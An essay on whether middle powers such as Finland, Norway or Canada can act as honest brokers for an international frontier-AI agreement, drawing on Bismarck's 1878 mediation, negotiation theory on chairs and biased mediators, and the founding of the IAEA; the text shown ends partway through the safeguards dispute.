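# Can a middle power broker an international AI agreement? Evidence from nuclear, climate and internet diplomacy

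## What is an honest broker, and which states count as middle powers?

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, asked the members of the United Nations to explore an international institution for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Twenty-two leaders signed the appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Neither the United States nor China, whose companies lead the field, signed it.

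Strong rivals have long failed to reach agreements that would benefit both sides, and weaker third states have sometimes offered to help. An honest broker is a third party that helps others agree and that they trust not to distort the result for its own gain. The candidates for this role on AI are middle powers, meaning states that have diplomatic, economic or technical weight but are not superpowers. AI diplomacy is young, so most of the evidence on whether middle powers can do the job comes from Cold War nuclear agreements, climate conferences and disputes over control of the internet.

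### Where the phrase comes from

Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, made the phrase "honest broker" famous in a speech to the Reichstag on 19 February 1878. Russia had just defeated the Ottoman Empire. Britain and Austria-Hungary were alarmed at what Russia might take, and members of the German parliament wanted to know what position Germany would adopt at the coming peace conference. In the speech, translated as *Bismarck as the "Honest Broker"*, he declined to tell them. He argued that if he published a programme, every government would know in advance how far German mediation could go, and those who disliked the programme would have a reason to be difficult. He compared himself to an honest broker "who really wishes to bring about a bargain", rather than an arbiter who announces the result and backs it with an empire's power.

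He meant that a government could test a secret wish on the broker first, to avoid a direct refusal from its opponent. The broker could also restart the conversation when two negotiators had fallen silent and each was too embarrassed to begin again.

Germany still had interests of its own. In the same speech, Bismarck said its foremost interest in the region was free passage for German shipping through the straits and along the Danube, and he named better treatment of Christians under Ottoman rule as another. He claimed only that nothing in dispute mattered enough to Germany to justify a quarrel with its neighbours. At the conference, by one account, he opened almost every statement by saying that Germany had no direct interest in eastern affairs, a stronger claim than he had made to the Reichstag.

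The Congress of Berlin met from 13 June to 13 July 1878. *Anton von Werner, The Congress of Berlin (1881)*, from the archive German History in Documents and Images (GHDI), calls Bismarck's offer to act as broker a major diplomatic triumph. But he rushed the proceedings, which unsettled the British delegates and, even more, the Ottoman ones, and the Russians later blamed him for what they had lost.

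As an honest broker in 1878, Bismarck had two advantages that Norway or Singapore may lack. Germany was a great power, and the delegates knew the size of its army. The rivals had also largely decided to talk before he offered his help, so he did not have to persuade them to negotiate. Austria-Hungary had proposed the conference, and Bismarck reckoned that Russia had as much reason as anyone to settle quickly.

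### Four jobs, and one that is different

Writers on AI now use the term more loosely. In *Moving beyond competition*, a University of Cambridge policy paper, Turobov, Coyle and Harding write that nations with technical expertise, balanced governance and diplomatic networks can serve as honest brokers. These are qualifications for brokering, which takes at least four forms. A state can be good at one and useless at another.

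Carrying messages is the form of brokering closest to Bismarck's description. In 1980 and 1981 Algerian diplomats passed proposals between the United States and Iran, which would not negotiate face to face over the American hostages in Tehran. A messenger needs access to both sides and a reputation for discretion, but little money or expertise in the subject.

Hosting and convening means supplying the place and sending the invitations. Whoever writes the guest list decides which governments, companies and scientists attend. The location can also be contested. In 1878 the powers argued over whether to meet in Vienna, Brussels, Baden-Baden or one of several other towns, though Bismarck thought the dispute was out of all proportion.

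He was much less relaxed about chairing, and said the presidency of a meeting on German soil would have to be German. The chair, or presidency, sets the order of business, usually holds the draft text, and judges when the remaining objections are weak enough to declare agreement. A broker can do the most good as chair, but can also cheat most easily, because a clause the chair puts into the draft tends to stay there unless a delegation works to remove it.

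Once an agreement exists, someone has to check compliance by reading reports, counting material or inspecting sites. States usually give this work to a secretariat, the permanent international staff of a treaty or organisation. The best-known example is the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, who use a system of accounting and inspection called safeguards to detect any diversion of nuclear material to weapons. A middle power can lend experts, laboratories or a headquarters to such a body, but the checks depend on the inspected states granting access.

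Leading a coalition that takes a side differs from all four, although the same governments often do it and may describe it in the same words. Mark Carney, the prime minister of Canada, gave the clearest recent statement of this approach at the World Economic Forum on 20 January 2026. In *Davos 2026*, Carney (2026) said that great powers had turned tariffs, finance and supply chains into weapons, and that a middle power which bargains alone with a hegemon bargains from weakness. His remedy was a different coalition for each issue. On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers" (giant cloud-computing companies).

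That is a plan for bargaining with the superpowers, whereas a broker works between them. The two activities call for opposite tactics. A coalition leader has to publish a programme so that others know what they are joining, but Bismarck thought a published programme would ruin him as a mediator. A government can still try one and then the other. Stubb wants the United States and China to join the September appeal later, according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), a Greek trade press report, and he has left the form of the institution open to avoid losing governments that distrust the UN.

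Carney said that middle powers should hold allies and rivals to the same standards, and that countries earn the right to principled positions by becoming less vulnerable to retaliation. A broker also needs this even-handedness and independence. Speaking at Davos the next day, Donald Trump replied that Canada lives because of the United States, the German broadcaster DW reported. A state that one rival regards as the other's dependant will have trouble carrying messages between them, let alone managing the draft agreement.

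### Which states are middle powers?

The idea of a middle power is older than the phrase "honest broker". In a January 2026 study, the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, traced it to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who placed a class of states between the great and the small, strong enough to stand without help from others. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the idea after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the new United Nations. Since then, scholars have identified middle powers mainly by rank, behaviour and specialised competence.

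The simplest test ranks states by population, output and military strength. Carnegie suggests that most members of the G20, the group of large economies, could qualify, other than the United States and China. That list excludes Norway and Finland, and of the countries whose leaders signed their AI appeal, only Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye are G20 members in their own right. DW nonetheless calls Finland a middle power. Rank also doesn't show how a state uses its power. *Testing middle power's collective action in a world of diffuse power*, an article on a group formed by Mexico, Indonesia, South Korea, Türkiye and Australia, argues that a place in the world's top twenty gives a country the capacity to act globally but doesn't determine how, why or where it will.

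The behavioural test comes mainly from *Relocating Middle Powers*, a 1993 study of Australia and Canada by Cooper, Higgott and Nossal. *Middle Powers and the Behavioural Model* (Efstathopoulos, 2018) summarises their definition. Middle powers prefer to act as good international citizens, seek multilateral solutions and take the initiative in crises. They build coalitions of like-minded states to get their way, and they make up for limited resources with ideas and diplomatic enterprise. They also concentrate on a few subjects, which Cooper named "niche diplomacy".

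Specialised competence can also serve as a test. On this view, a country of modest size counts as a middle power in a field where it has unusual skill or standing, and perhaps in no other. This may be the most useful test for brokering, since a chair who does not understand the subject cannot write a compromise text that works. It also makes the label temporary and specific to the field, so a state could be a middle power on fisheries but not on AI.

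Scholars have never agreed on which test should decide what counts as a middle power. *A balancing act*, from the Dutch institute Clingendael, repeats an old description of the middle power as "a role in search of an actor". Carnegie found no agreed definition, thresholds or list, and noted that several obvious candidates would reject the label. India expects to be a great power, and Brazil prefers to be called a major or emerging one. France and the United Kingdom were once great powers and still hold permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Even Canada, the standard example, is disputed. A paper from the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto describes Canada under Carney as an emerging "principal power".

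The behavioural test is also circular. Efstathopoulos reports the standard complaint that middle powers are defined as the states that practise middle-power diplomacy, and middle-power diplomacy as whatever middle powers do. He answers it partly by requiring that a state also secure the outcomes it wants. That may suit a general theory, but it would not work for an inquiry into whether middle powers can broker agreements, because any state that failed would not count as a middle power and the answer would always be yes. It is safer to define the group by weight alone, to include Britain, France and India whatever they call themselves, and to treat good citizenship and competence as qualities that a given state may or may not have.

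Higgott (2026), writing more than thirty years after the book he co-wrote, judges that the picture of middle powers as good international citizens was always overstated and is now out of date. The states he has in mind today, many of them in the global South, hedge between Washington and Beijing issue by issue. India, for example, works with the United States on security in the Indian Ocean, buys Russian oil and negotiates with China over their border. Such a state is an unreliable coalition member, but it may be a better messenger than a loyal ally because both sides are used to dealing with it. Carnegie also stresses this independence, quoting former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans, who said that a credible middle power is "nobody's deputy sheriff".

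### How states make an agreement

A broker has far more influence over the early stages of a treaty than the later ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which prohibits all nuclear test explosions, shows why.

Negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began with a mandate, a decision by governments to negotiate on a stated subject in a stated place. Talks opened at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in January 1994, and delegations worked on a draft text with square brackets around every disputed passage. In 1996, with disputes still unresolved, the chair, Dutch diplomat Jaap Ramaker, put forward a text without brackets that included his own compromises. The conference adopts texts by consensus, which means that no state formally objects, and India objected. Australia then took the same text to the UN General Assembly, which can adopt texts by vote, and the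 Assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

Adopting a treaty does not bind any state to it. A government signs to show that it intends to join, and it accepts the full obligations only when it ratifies, usually after its parliament has approved. The United States signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, but the Senate voted against ratification in 1999. China has signed but not ratified. A treaty enters into force only after the particular states, or the number of states, specified in its text have ratified it. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 listed states, including the United States, China and India, and is still not in force after thirty years.

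A Dutch chair and an Australian manoeuvre got a text adopted over a large state's objection, but neither government could control what the Senate did. The September appeal on AI has not yet led to an adopted text. As the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), the appeal neither creates an agency nor makes testing compulsory, and governments would have to negotiate the details.

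### Binding, quasi-binding, and the companies in two countries

A binding agreement is a treaty that creates legal obligations for the states that ratify it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, for example, states without nuclear weapons undertake not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards. A quasi-binding agreement relies on reporting, review, market access or reputation instead of the legal force of a treaty. For example, members of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body against money laundering, issue recommendations, review one another's laws and publish a list of countries with serious gaps, which makes banks wary of business from those countries. An agreement's legal form is a poor guide to its practical effect. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while many governments have rewritten their financial laws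 to get off the task force's list, although no treaty required them to.

For AI, either form has to reach the companies that train frontier models. Training takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, data centres and electricity to run them, and a great deal of capital. Most of the firms with these resources are American or Chinese. Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in the Hindustan Times in March 2026 (*This moment in history & role of middle powers*) that this dominance leaves middle powers with little bargaining leverage on AI. He also doubts that such a mixed group has common interests, which is a much stronger objection to a coalition than to a single broker, who doesn't need a united group's support. The lack of leverage is harder to overcome. Washington and Beijing can order developers on their own territory to test a model before release, while other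 governments have few means of compulsion beyond threatening to keep the model out of their markets. If neither superpower joined, an AI treaty could enter into force with a hundred parties and still place no legal duty on the governments that host most of the leading developers.

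## How can a weaker state change what stronger states agree to?

A middle power that cannot compel the United States or China may still change what they agree to. It may know something about one rival that the other doesn't, control the draft they are negotiating, or have something to offer them. Political scientists disagree about how much these advantages matter and whether neutrality helps.

### What a chair can do

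Governments guard their authority closely, yet they let one delegate run the meeting. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations* (2006), Jonas Tallberg argues that they do this because of the ways talks go wrong without a chair. He returned to the subject in *The Power of the Chair* (2010).

One danger is what he calls agenda failure. With many states, issues and proposals, delegates can spend months deciding what to discuss, and where a conference votes, it may find that every proposal loses to some other. Suppose that three equally large groups of states are voting on AI proposals. The first group ranks testing of AI models first, incident reporting second and limits on chips third. The second prefers reporting, then chip limits, then testing, and the third prefers chip limits, then testing, then reporting. Testing beats reporting by two groups to one, reporting beats chip limits,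 and chip limits beat testing. A chair who fixes the order of votes ends this cycle and may also choose the winner. If each group votes for what it prefers in every round, the proposal that the chair holds back until the final round will win.

Negotiation failure is the problem brokers most often claim to solve. States hide what they would accept, because a delegation that reveals its limit will probably be held to it. For example, two states might have to share the cost of an inspectorate, 100 million dollars a year. One would pay up to 60 million and the other up to 55 million, but each has told the other it won't go above 40 million. These offers total only 80 million, so the talks look hopeless. A chair who has heard both real limits in private knows that 115 million is available and can propose that each pay 50 million.

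Tallberg's third problem, representation failure, arises when the negotiating group has to deal with outsiders, such as a non-member state or another organisation. The group's governments can't all conduct those talks, so they let the chair speak for them.

To do these jobs, the chair draws on information and control of procedure that the other delegations lack. Delegations tell the chair their limits in confidence, and the secretariat supplies technical and legal knowledge that a small delegation would struggle to gather alone. The chair also influences how often the parties meet, whether they meet in plenary or in small groups, and whether they work from rival proposals or one draft. Within a session, the chair decides who speaks and sums up what the meeting has agreed. Blavoukos and Bourantonis add a third resource, political capital, which comes from the chair's legitimacy, authority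 and political support.

The single negotiating text combines information and procedure. The chair meets the delegations separately, asks what each could not accept, and then writes a complete draft that belongs to none of them. The delegations criticise it and the chair revises it, repeatedly, until further changes would lose as much support as they gain. The chair then asks them to accept or reject the whole text. This is easier than merging rival drafts, because a government can accept the chair's wording without visibly giving in to its opponent, and can weigh a loss in one article against a gain in another. American mediators used roughly this method at Camp David in 1978, taking Egypt and Israel through 23 drafts in 13 days.

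A weaker state can use this method too. At the UN conference on the law of the sea in 1975, the president, Hamilton Shirley Amerasinghe of Sri Lanka, asked the committee chairs to write a single text because the delegations had not produced one. Later drafts built on that text, and the conference adopted a convention in 1982, but the United States voted against it. As with the test-ban treaty, influence over the text did not bring control over whether a superpower joined.

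A chair can also use these powers to cheat. In the inspectorate example, both states would sign any deal in which the first pays between 45 and 60 million. A chair who quietly favours the second state can propose that the first pay 60 million, and may still be thanked for rescuing the talks. Tallberg assumes that chairs make agreement more likely and, when they can, steer it towards the version they prefer.

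How far a chair can steer a negotiation depends on the decision rules. Where every state must consent, the chair has to satisfy the most reluctant delegation and has little room to pursue its own aims. Majority voting leaves more room because the chair doesn't need every delegation's support. States also guard against a self-interested chair through how they fill the office. They may rotate it among themselves or give it to an international official, who usually wants a more ambitious agreement than many governments do. If they elect a chair from among themselves, Tallberg expects them to look for a country whose preferences are weak or near the middle. A middle power with no leading AI company might qualify, although it may also know less about AI.

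Tallberg also sets out a rival explanation, in which chairs behave impartially because they and everyone else think a chair should. A chair who breaks this norm loses the legitimacy that made delegates listen. Research on climate talks gives this explanation some support. Walker and Biedenkopf (2020), in *Why Do Only Some Chairs Act as Successful Mediators?*, found that negotiators let a chair go beyond procedure and mediate when they trust her competence and good faith. *The ‘power of process’* attributes much of the difference between failure at Copenhagen in 2009 and agreement at Cancún in 2010 to how the hosts and the UN managed the talks, since power and interests had hardly changed. Neither finding settles whether chairs act from duty or self-interest, because a selfish chair who wants to keep delegates' trust will often behave impartially too.

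### Ideas, skill and leverage

A state can also lead without chairing the talks. *Political leadership and regime formation* (Young, 1991) distinguishes structural, entrepreneurial and intellectual leadership in the negotiations that create international institutions. Structural leaders turn material power, such as a large market or an army, into bargaining leverage. Entrepreneurial leaders use negotiating skill to present issues in a workable form, invent options and put together a deal. Intellectual leaders supply the ideas that shape how others understand the problem, often years before formal talks begin.

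On AI, only the United States and China can offer structural leadership on a large scale. A middle power could supply entrepreneurial or intellectual leadership, though these work at quite different speeds. A good diplomat may rescue a clause overnight, while a new idea has to spread through ministries and universities before it affects negotiators' instructions. Young described entrepreneurial leaders as pursuing their own goals, much as Tallberg describes chairs.

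Skill and ideas may not move a government that is content to wait. Saadia Touval and William Zartman, who edited a collection of mediation cases in 1985, therefore treat leverage as central to mediation. They use the term to cover more than money and threats. A mediator can persuade a government that its future without a deal would be worse than it thinks, or extract from one side an offer that will attract the other. It can threaten to abandon the mediation. A richer or better-armed mediator can also withhold resources from one party, shift them to the other, or add something of its own to make the settlement more valuable.

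Norway or Singapore can use persuasion, extraction and the threat to leave, but these work only on parties that want a way out of their present position. If two rivals each think time is on their side, a mediator's threat to leave puts no pressure on them. The resources that might change their minds, such as security guarantees or access to a very large market, belong mostly to great powers and to blocs such as the European Union.

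Touval also argued in 1975 that a mediator need not be impartial to be accepted or to succeed. On this view, a government may welcome a mediator with close ties to its opponent, since those ties may allow the mediator to secure the opponent's consent.

### Would the rivals believe an honest broker?

Touval's point is about what a mediator can do for the parties. In *Which Side Are You On?* (2002 working paper, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 2003), Andrew Kydd raised a more awkward problem about what a mediator can tell them.

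Kydd begins with two attempts to persuade a government that its enemy would fight. In 1982 Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, tried to convince the Argentine junta that Britain would go to war over the Falkland Islands. General Leopoldo Galtieri, the junta's leader, replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999 Viktor Chernomyrdin, a Russian envoy, told the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević that he had to take a NATO ground invasion of Kosovo seriously, and Milošević gave way. The facts made both warnings credible, but Kydd argues that they had different results because of who delivered them. Haig sympathised with Britain, so he had every reason to persuade Argentina to back down, whether or not Britain would fight. Russia was on Serbia's side, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate NATO's determination.

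A government has an obvious reason to distrust its opponent's friend. Kydd argues that it should also distrust a neutral party, and some arithmetic shows why.

Two states, A and B, are dividing something worth 100. A can offer B 50, which B always accepts, or 30, which B accepts only if it is weak. A tough B refuses 30, and the resulting conflict leaves A with 20. A thinks there is a 0.3 chance that B is tough. Offering 50 leaves A with 50. Offering 30 leaves A with 70 if B is weak and 20 if B is tough, an average of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55. A therefore offers 30, and conflict follows in 30% of cases.

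If a mediator knows whether B is tough or weak, and A believes what the mediator says, A offers 50 to a tough B and 30 to a weak one. A's expected result rises to 0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 70 = 64, and there is no conflict.

A mediator who wanted only peace would have no motive to lie if its knowledge were perfect, since either message would lead to a settlement. But Kydd's model allows for mistakes. Suppose the mediator misjudges B one time in ten. When its evidence points to a weak B, there is still a 1-in-22 chance that B is tough, so an honest report would encourage A to make an offer that might start a conflict. Saying "tough" removes that risk, so the mediator will say it whatever it has learned. A can work this out, so it ignores the message and gambles as before.

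A mediator who also wants A to do well has a reason to report honestly when the evidence suggests B is weak, because the report raises A's average result from 50 to almost 68. If the mediator thinks this gain is worth a 1-in-22 risk of conflict, it will tell A to press its demand. A therefore has reason to believe the same mediator when it says B is tough.

| Who advises A | A's expected result | Chance of conflict |
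|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or a mediator who wants only peace and can be wrong | 55 | 30% |
| A mediator who also favours A and is wrong one time in ten | 61.7 | 3% |
| A mediator who also favours A and is never wrong | 64 | 0% |

The mediator needs only a slight bias towards A, and too much would be as bad as none. Kydd finds an upper limit. Beyond it, the mediator is so attached to A's cause that it would urge A to demand more even when A, knowing the same facts, would choose caution. A couldn't trust encouragement from such a mediator, which Kydd describes as "more royalist than the king".

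B might accept a mediator who favours A because, in this example, it has nothing to lose. Without mediation, a weak B gets an offer of 30 and a tough B gets a conflict, while the mediator might secure an offer of 50. In Kydd's fuller model, A can choose from a range of offers, and a weak B may have reason to fear being exposed as weak. But refusing the mediator would not help B hide its weakness if governments generally read refusal as an attempt to do so. They might instead read it as a sign of strength, in which case mediation would collapse. NATO wanted a Russian envoy because only someone on Serbia's side could make NATO's threat believable in Belgrade.

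A truthful mediator can also make conflict more likely. If the chance that B is tough rises from 0.3 to 0.5, A's gamble is worth only 45, so without advice A offers 50 and avoids conflict. With a mediator who is wrong one time in ten, A presses its demand whenever it hears that B is weak, and conflict occurs in 5% of cases. Kydd found similar cases in his own model, but thought mediators would seldom encounter them, because a dispute in which one side is already prepared to concede rarely needs a mediator.

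The model leaves out how the mediator learns about B. B wants to seem tough, so it will tell the mediator that it is, and the mediator has to discount the claim. Better evidence must come from research, conversations with third parties or intelligence services, and small states do not usually have the best intelligence. Closeness to one side can also alienate the other. Haig could judge British resolve well because he had worked with British officials for years, but Argentina would not listen to him for the same reason. Good mediators of this sort are rare because they need to know one side well while sympathising with the other.

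### When a neutral state can be believed

If governments can catch a neutral state lying and stop using it as a mediator, the loss of later work might outweigh the benefit of lying now. Kydd accepts this in principle, but the lie is hard to catch. If the mediator says that B is tough and A makes a generous offer, B accepts and nobody finds out whether it would have accepted less. Concern for reputation should therefore keep a mediator more honest when archives, leaks or later negotiations can expose what it knew.

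A weaker state can also influence stronger ones by supplying evidence they can check. Kydd's argument concerns private information about resolve, which is hard to inspect. But many negotiations also depend on facts that neither side knows, such as whether seismometers can distinguish a nuclear test from an earthquake. Both sides may benefit from a correct answer, and a neutral expert has little reason to give a false one. If the expert also publishes its method, a suspicious government can repeat the work. In AI negotiations, this favours a middle power that brings a reliable way to test models over one that claims to know Washington's or Beijing's resolve.

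Kydd later gave neutral mediators a larger role. In *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (2006), he considered whether an opponent will keep its side of a bargain, rather than whether it will fight. A mediator who favours one state will be tempted to vouch for it even if it plans to cheat, so the other state will discount the assurance. Both states have more reason to believe a mediator who would dislike seeing either side exploited.

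An "honest" broker therefore needs different qualities for different tasks. A state that wants to warn a superpower that its rival will not back down may benefit from being that superpower's friend, while one that wants to assure both superpowers that a promise is sound should be more neutral. Few governments could do both in the same negotiation, though two governments might divide the work.

### Biased and neutral mediators in the data

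Statistical studies conflict on whether bias helps a mediator, but two found that it has benefits. Isak Svensson's *Who Brings Which Peace?* (2009) compared civil-war peace agreements from 1989 to 2004 and found that those reached with a biased mediator were more likely to provide for power-sharing, outside security guarantees and justice. Svensson argues that a neutral mediator mainly wants the war to end and may hurry the parties into a thin agreement, while a biased one makes sure the text protects its own side. Burcu Savun's *Information, Bias, and Mediation Success* (2008) found that in conflicts between states, mediators did better when they had information about the disputants, and that bias also helped.

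Kydd cites broadly similar evidence from an earlier study by Christopher Gelpi, who examined mediation by state leaders in crises from 1918 to 1988. The state that had made the challenge tended to do worse when the mediator was its ally. This fits Kydd's account, in which a friendly mediator can persuade its own side to ask for less. But an ally can also restrain a government by threatening to withdraw support, which doesn't require the ally to be especially credible as a mediator.

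Beber (2012), in *International Mediation, Selection Effects, and the Question of Bias*, reached the opposite conclusion, that biased mediators are relatively ineffective. He also argued that the third parties most likely to resolve a dispute are unlikely to take it on, because a state with no stake in a conflict has less reason to spend time and money on it than a state that favours one side.

International organisations offer another comparison, since their members may support different sides. *Leanings and Dealings* covers every case in which such an organisation mediated in a civil war between 1975 and 2004. Organisations whose members backed both sides did better than those whose members had stayed out. They were balanced because each side had a supporter among the members, not because the members were indifferent. Organisations with significant trade leverage also had more success.

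These findings are hard to compare, partly because mediators are not assigned to disputes at random. Governments often try to settle alone and ask for help after they fail, so mediators get hard cases. Suppose Norway accepts wars that no other mediator will take, while a great power steps in only when its client is ready to settle. The great power will have the better record even if its diplomats are no more skilful. Beber's volunteers create the same kind of distortion. A statistical model can correct for it only if the researcher can measure what made the case hard and what made the mediator accept it, but outsiders cannot observe how ready the parties are to settle.

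In theory, the difference between biased and neutral mediators might even disappear after this selection. The model in *Biased Mediation* implies that disputants accept a biased mediator if the bias isn't too strong, and that an accepted mediator promotes peace as effectively as a neutral one would. The studies also measure different outcomes, and a mediator who is good at getting signatures can be bad at getting provisions that last.

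Most of this evidence comes from wars, many of them civil wars, in which the mediator could see who was winning and a ceasefire brought immediate relief. A negotiation over AI would involve more governments and companies, and would have no front line. The statistics show that brokers need not be neutral, but they are too weak to show that a middle power should choose a side.

### Do strong states need a broker at all?

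Andrew Moravcsik (1999), in *A New Statecraft?*, doubted that outside entrepreneurs matter much. Governments have thousands of trained officials, long experience of negotiating and far more at stake than any mediator, so it is not obvious why they would need someone else to find a deal for them. Most studies of successful mediators start with a successful negotiation and an energetic individual, such as Tommy Koh of Singapore in the law of the sea talks, and then credit the success to that individual. They rarely examine whether an interested government would have done the same work if the mediator had not.

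Moravcsik tested the claim on five major European Community bargains: the Treaty of Rome, the common agricultural policy, the European Monetary System, the Single European Act and the Maastricht Treaty. Officials of the Community's institutions tried to influence these negotiations, and several are reputed to have had great influence. He found that they played a unique role only in the Single European Act of the 1980s, where they helped governments reach a more efficient deal but did not impose their own preferences. In the other four negotiations, their interventions were usually late, redundant or futile, and sometimes counterproductive.

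Moravcsik separately tested whether governments need an honest broker. If they did, they would misread one another's preferences, fail to produce compromises themselves and regard international officials as more impartial than other governments. Brokers would also matter most where the parties were fighting hardest over who gets what, as they did over farm subsidies. Replying to Young's criticism in *Theory and Method in the Study of International Negotiation*, Moravcsik (1999) reported that the evidence supported none of these predictions.

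His theoretical objection challenges the core of Tallberg's account, because a government that hides its limit from a rival has a similar reason to hide it from a mediator. In the inspectorate example, the state that would pay 60 million might tell the chair that it could pay only 46 million. Tallberg can answer that disclosure is less dangerous when a discreet chair passes on only what will not hurt the speaker. But the state still has some incentive to misstate its limit, because the chair will use its answer when drafting the compromise.

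Moravcsik thinks the main obstacle is often domestic. Elections, ministries and industries determine what a government can accept, and a better chair of the talks can do little about them. Young had cited the long Cold War arms talks as evidence that states find it hard to bargain. Moravcsik replied that those talks moved slowly while some governments were unenthusiastic, then concluded almost at once after Mikhail Gorbachev changed what the Soviet Union wanted, without a broker finding a formula the superpowers had missed.

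This should worry anyone who hopes to broker an AI agreement. If Washington or Beijing has decided that it would rather race, more compromise texts will not solve the problem. A middle power may still be able to change the domestic debate, for instance with evidence of a danger that officials had not taken seriously, but that is closer to what Young calls intellectual leadership than to chairing a meeting.

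The European cases were also unusually easy for governments to negotiate without outside help. The Community's members were democracies whose ministers met dozens of times a year, and they could read one another's parliamentary debates. Moravcsik accepted that states may find it harder to reach a good bargain when there are more parties or looser rules. The United States and China are much less open with each other, so they can more easily misjudge each other, and a third party could perhaps help.

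Moravcsik's criticism was aimed at international officials, and he noted that smaller governments can mediate very effectively. In European high-technology cooperation, he found that negotiations tended to succeed when national governments, rather than the Community's officials, took the initiative. He also thought that American mediation in the Middle East worked because the United States could pay for agreement, which is much harder for Norway or Singapore.

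## Who brokered the IAEA's founding and the Non-Proliferation Treaty?

The IAEA Statute of 1956 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 are good tests of Moravcsik's doubt that governments need brokers, because both superpowers came to want these agreements and dozens of weaker states took part. Middle powers may have turned a superpower project into a bargain that the rest of the world could accept, or the United States and the Soviet Union may have agreed on the main terms once their interests met, leaving other states to edit the text. To tell which happened, we need to know who proposed which clause, and the evidence for that is patchy.

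### From Eisenhower's speech to twelve negotiators

On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give an international agency some of their fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can fuel reactors or bombs. The agency would distribute it for peaceful use. The Soviet Union wanted governments to renounce nuclear weapons first, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, warned that the scheme would spread weapon-grade material around the world. David Fischer's official history of the agency (1997) quotes an American official, Gerard Smith, who had to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the technology better than Dulles did.

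The United States told the Soviet Union in May 1954 that it would found the IAEA with or without Soviet help. That December, Britain gave the State Department the first draft of a statute, and the United States replied with its own draft. Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, South Africa and later Portugal joined the drafting, most of them because they produced uranium, which was then scarce. The eight governments planned to agree on the text and set up the agency before inviting other countries to join.

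The Soviet Union changed course on 18 July 1955, when it agreed to join the talks and offered the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. On 1 October it accepted the Western draft as a basis for negotiation but asked for substantial amendments, according to an American document published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington. Fischer treats the change as part of the thaw after Stalin's death and mentions no intermediary.

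Developing countries had already objected to their exclusion. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), an account by two Americans who worked on the negotiations, quotes a Burmese delegate who told the General Assembly in 1954 that Asia and Latin America should have had a part in organising the agency. But the proposal to enlarge the group to twelve came from the Soviet Union. On 27 February 1956 the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the original eight in Washington. In eight weeks the twelve produced a draft that kept the structure of the Western text and was close to the Statute in force today.

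### Who would sit on the board

The twelve gave most of the agency's power to a Board of Governors, which would appoint inspectors, approve safeguards agreements and judge whether a state had broken one. Governments with nuclear ambitions therefore wanted a permanent seat. The negotiators considered weighting votes by contribution but had no good way to compare contributions of different materials. They also rejected naming permanent members, because nobody could predict which states would still lead the field in twenty years.

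The Western draft proposed a board of 16, with one seat for each of the five leading nuclear states, five shared among eight uranium producers, and six elected by the full membership. According to Fischer, the Indian delegation then devised the formula that the agency still uses in expanded form. The formula divides the world into eight regions and awards seats by rule, without naming the countries.

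| Seats | Rule | Expected holders in 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Most advanced in nuclear technology anywhere | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada |
| 5 | Most advanced in each region that the top five leave out | Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan, Australia |
| 2 | Uranium producers, alternating in pairs | Belgium and Portugal; Czechoslovakia and Poland |
| 1 | Supplier of technical assistance | Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden in turn |
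| 10 | Elected for two years by all members | Seven by region, three from anywhere |

The formula guaranteed India a seat and also benefited the rest of the drafting group. Nine of the twelve members could expect to hold a seat continuously, and the other three could expect one every second year.

Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French delegate, described the same compromise in a memoir published by the IAEA but did not say who wrote it. He recalled that India and the Soviet Union both pressed for broad geographical representation, and that governments settled the matter through diplomatic channels in April, after the Washington meeting. He also remembered the Belgian delegate, Pierre Ryckmans, as a major conciliator but gave no example of what Ryckmans settled. India probably wrote the formula, and it was certainly among the countries that benefited from it.

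The twelve then defended their draft before 82 states at a conference in New York, which opened on 20 September 1956 and elected a Brazilian, J.C. Muniz, as its president. They had also drafted the rules of procedure. Amendments needed a two-thirds majority, and delegations had only eight working days to submit them. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria tried to give Africa and the Middle East more seats, and the vote split 26 to 26 with 18 abstentions. The American, Soviet and Indian delegates had all urged the conference not to change the formula. Bechhoefer and Stein record two concessions to the critics. States from Asia, Africa and Latin America would fill all six elected places on the commission that prepared the agency's opening, and the agency would consider a review of the Statute after five years. Too few members wanted the review when the time came.

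States outside the twelve had more success on other points. Indonesia and Pakistan secured the right of the General Conference, the annual meeting of all members, to discuss anything within the scope of the Statute and make recommendations on it. Britain had first persuaded them to address these recommendations to "the membership" instead of "the members", which made it harder to single out one state. About half of the amendments put to a vote passed. Fischer still judges the final text to be essentially the same as the twelve-nation draft, with a slight shift of power towards the General Conference.

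### India and the plutonium clause

The dispute over safeguards nearly wrecked the conference. In Washington the United States had proposed detailed inspection rules, modelled on its own agreements with countries that bought its nuclear technology. Any state that received the agency's help would have to accept the rules, but the nuclear powers would escape inspection because they didn't need help. Developing states saw safeguards as an attempt by the great powers to limit access to nuclear technology, according to the Arms Control Association's review of the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich's book *Inspectors for Peace*.

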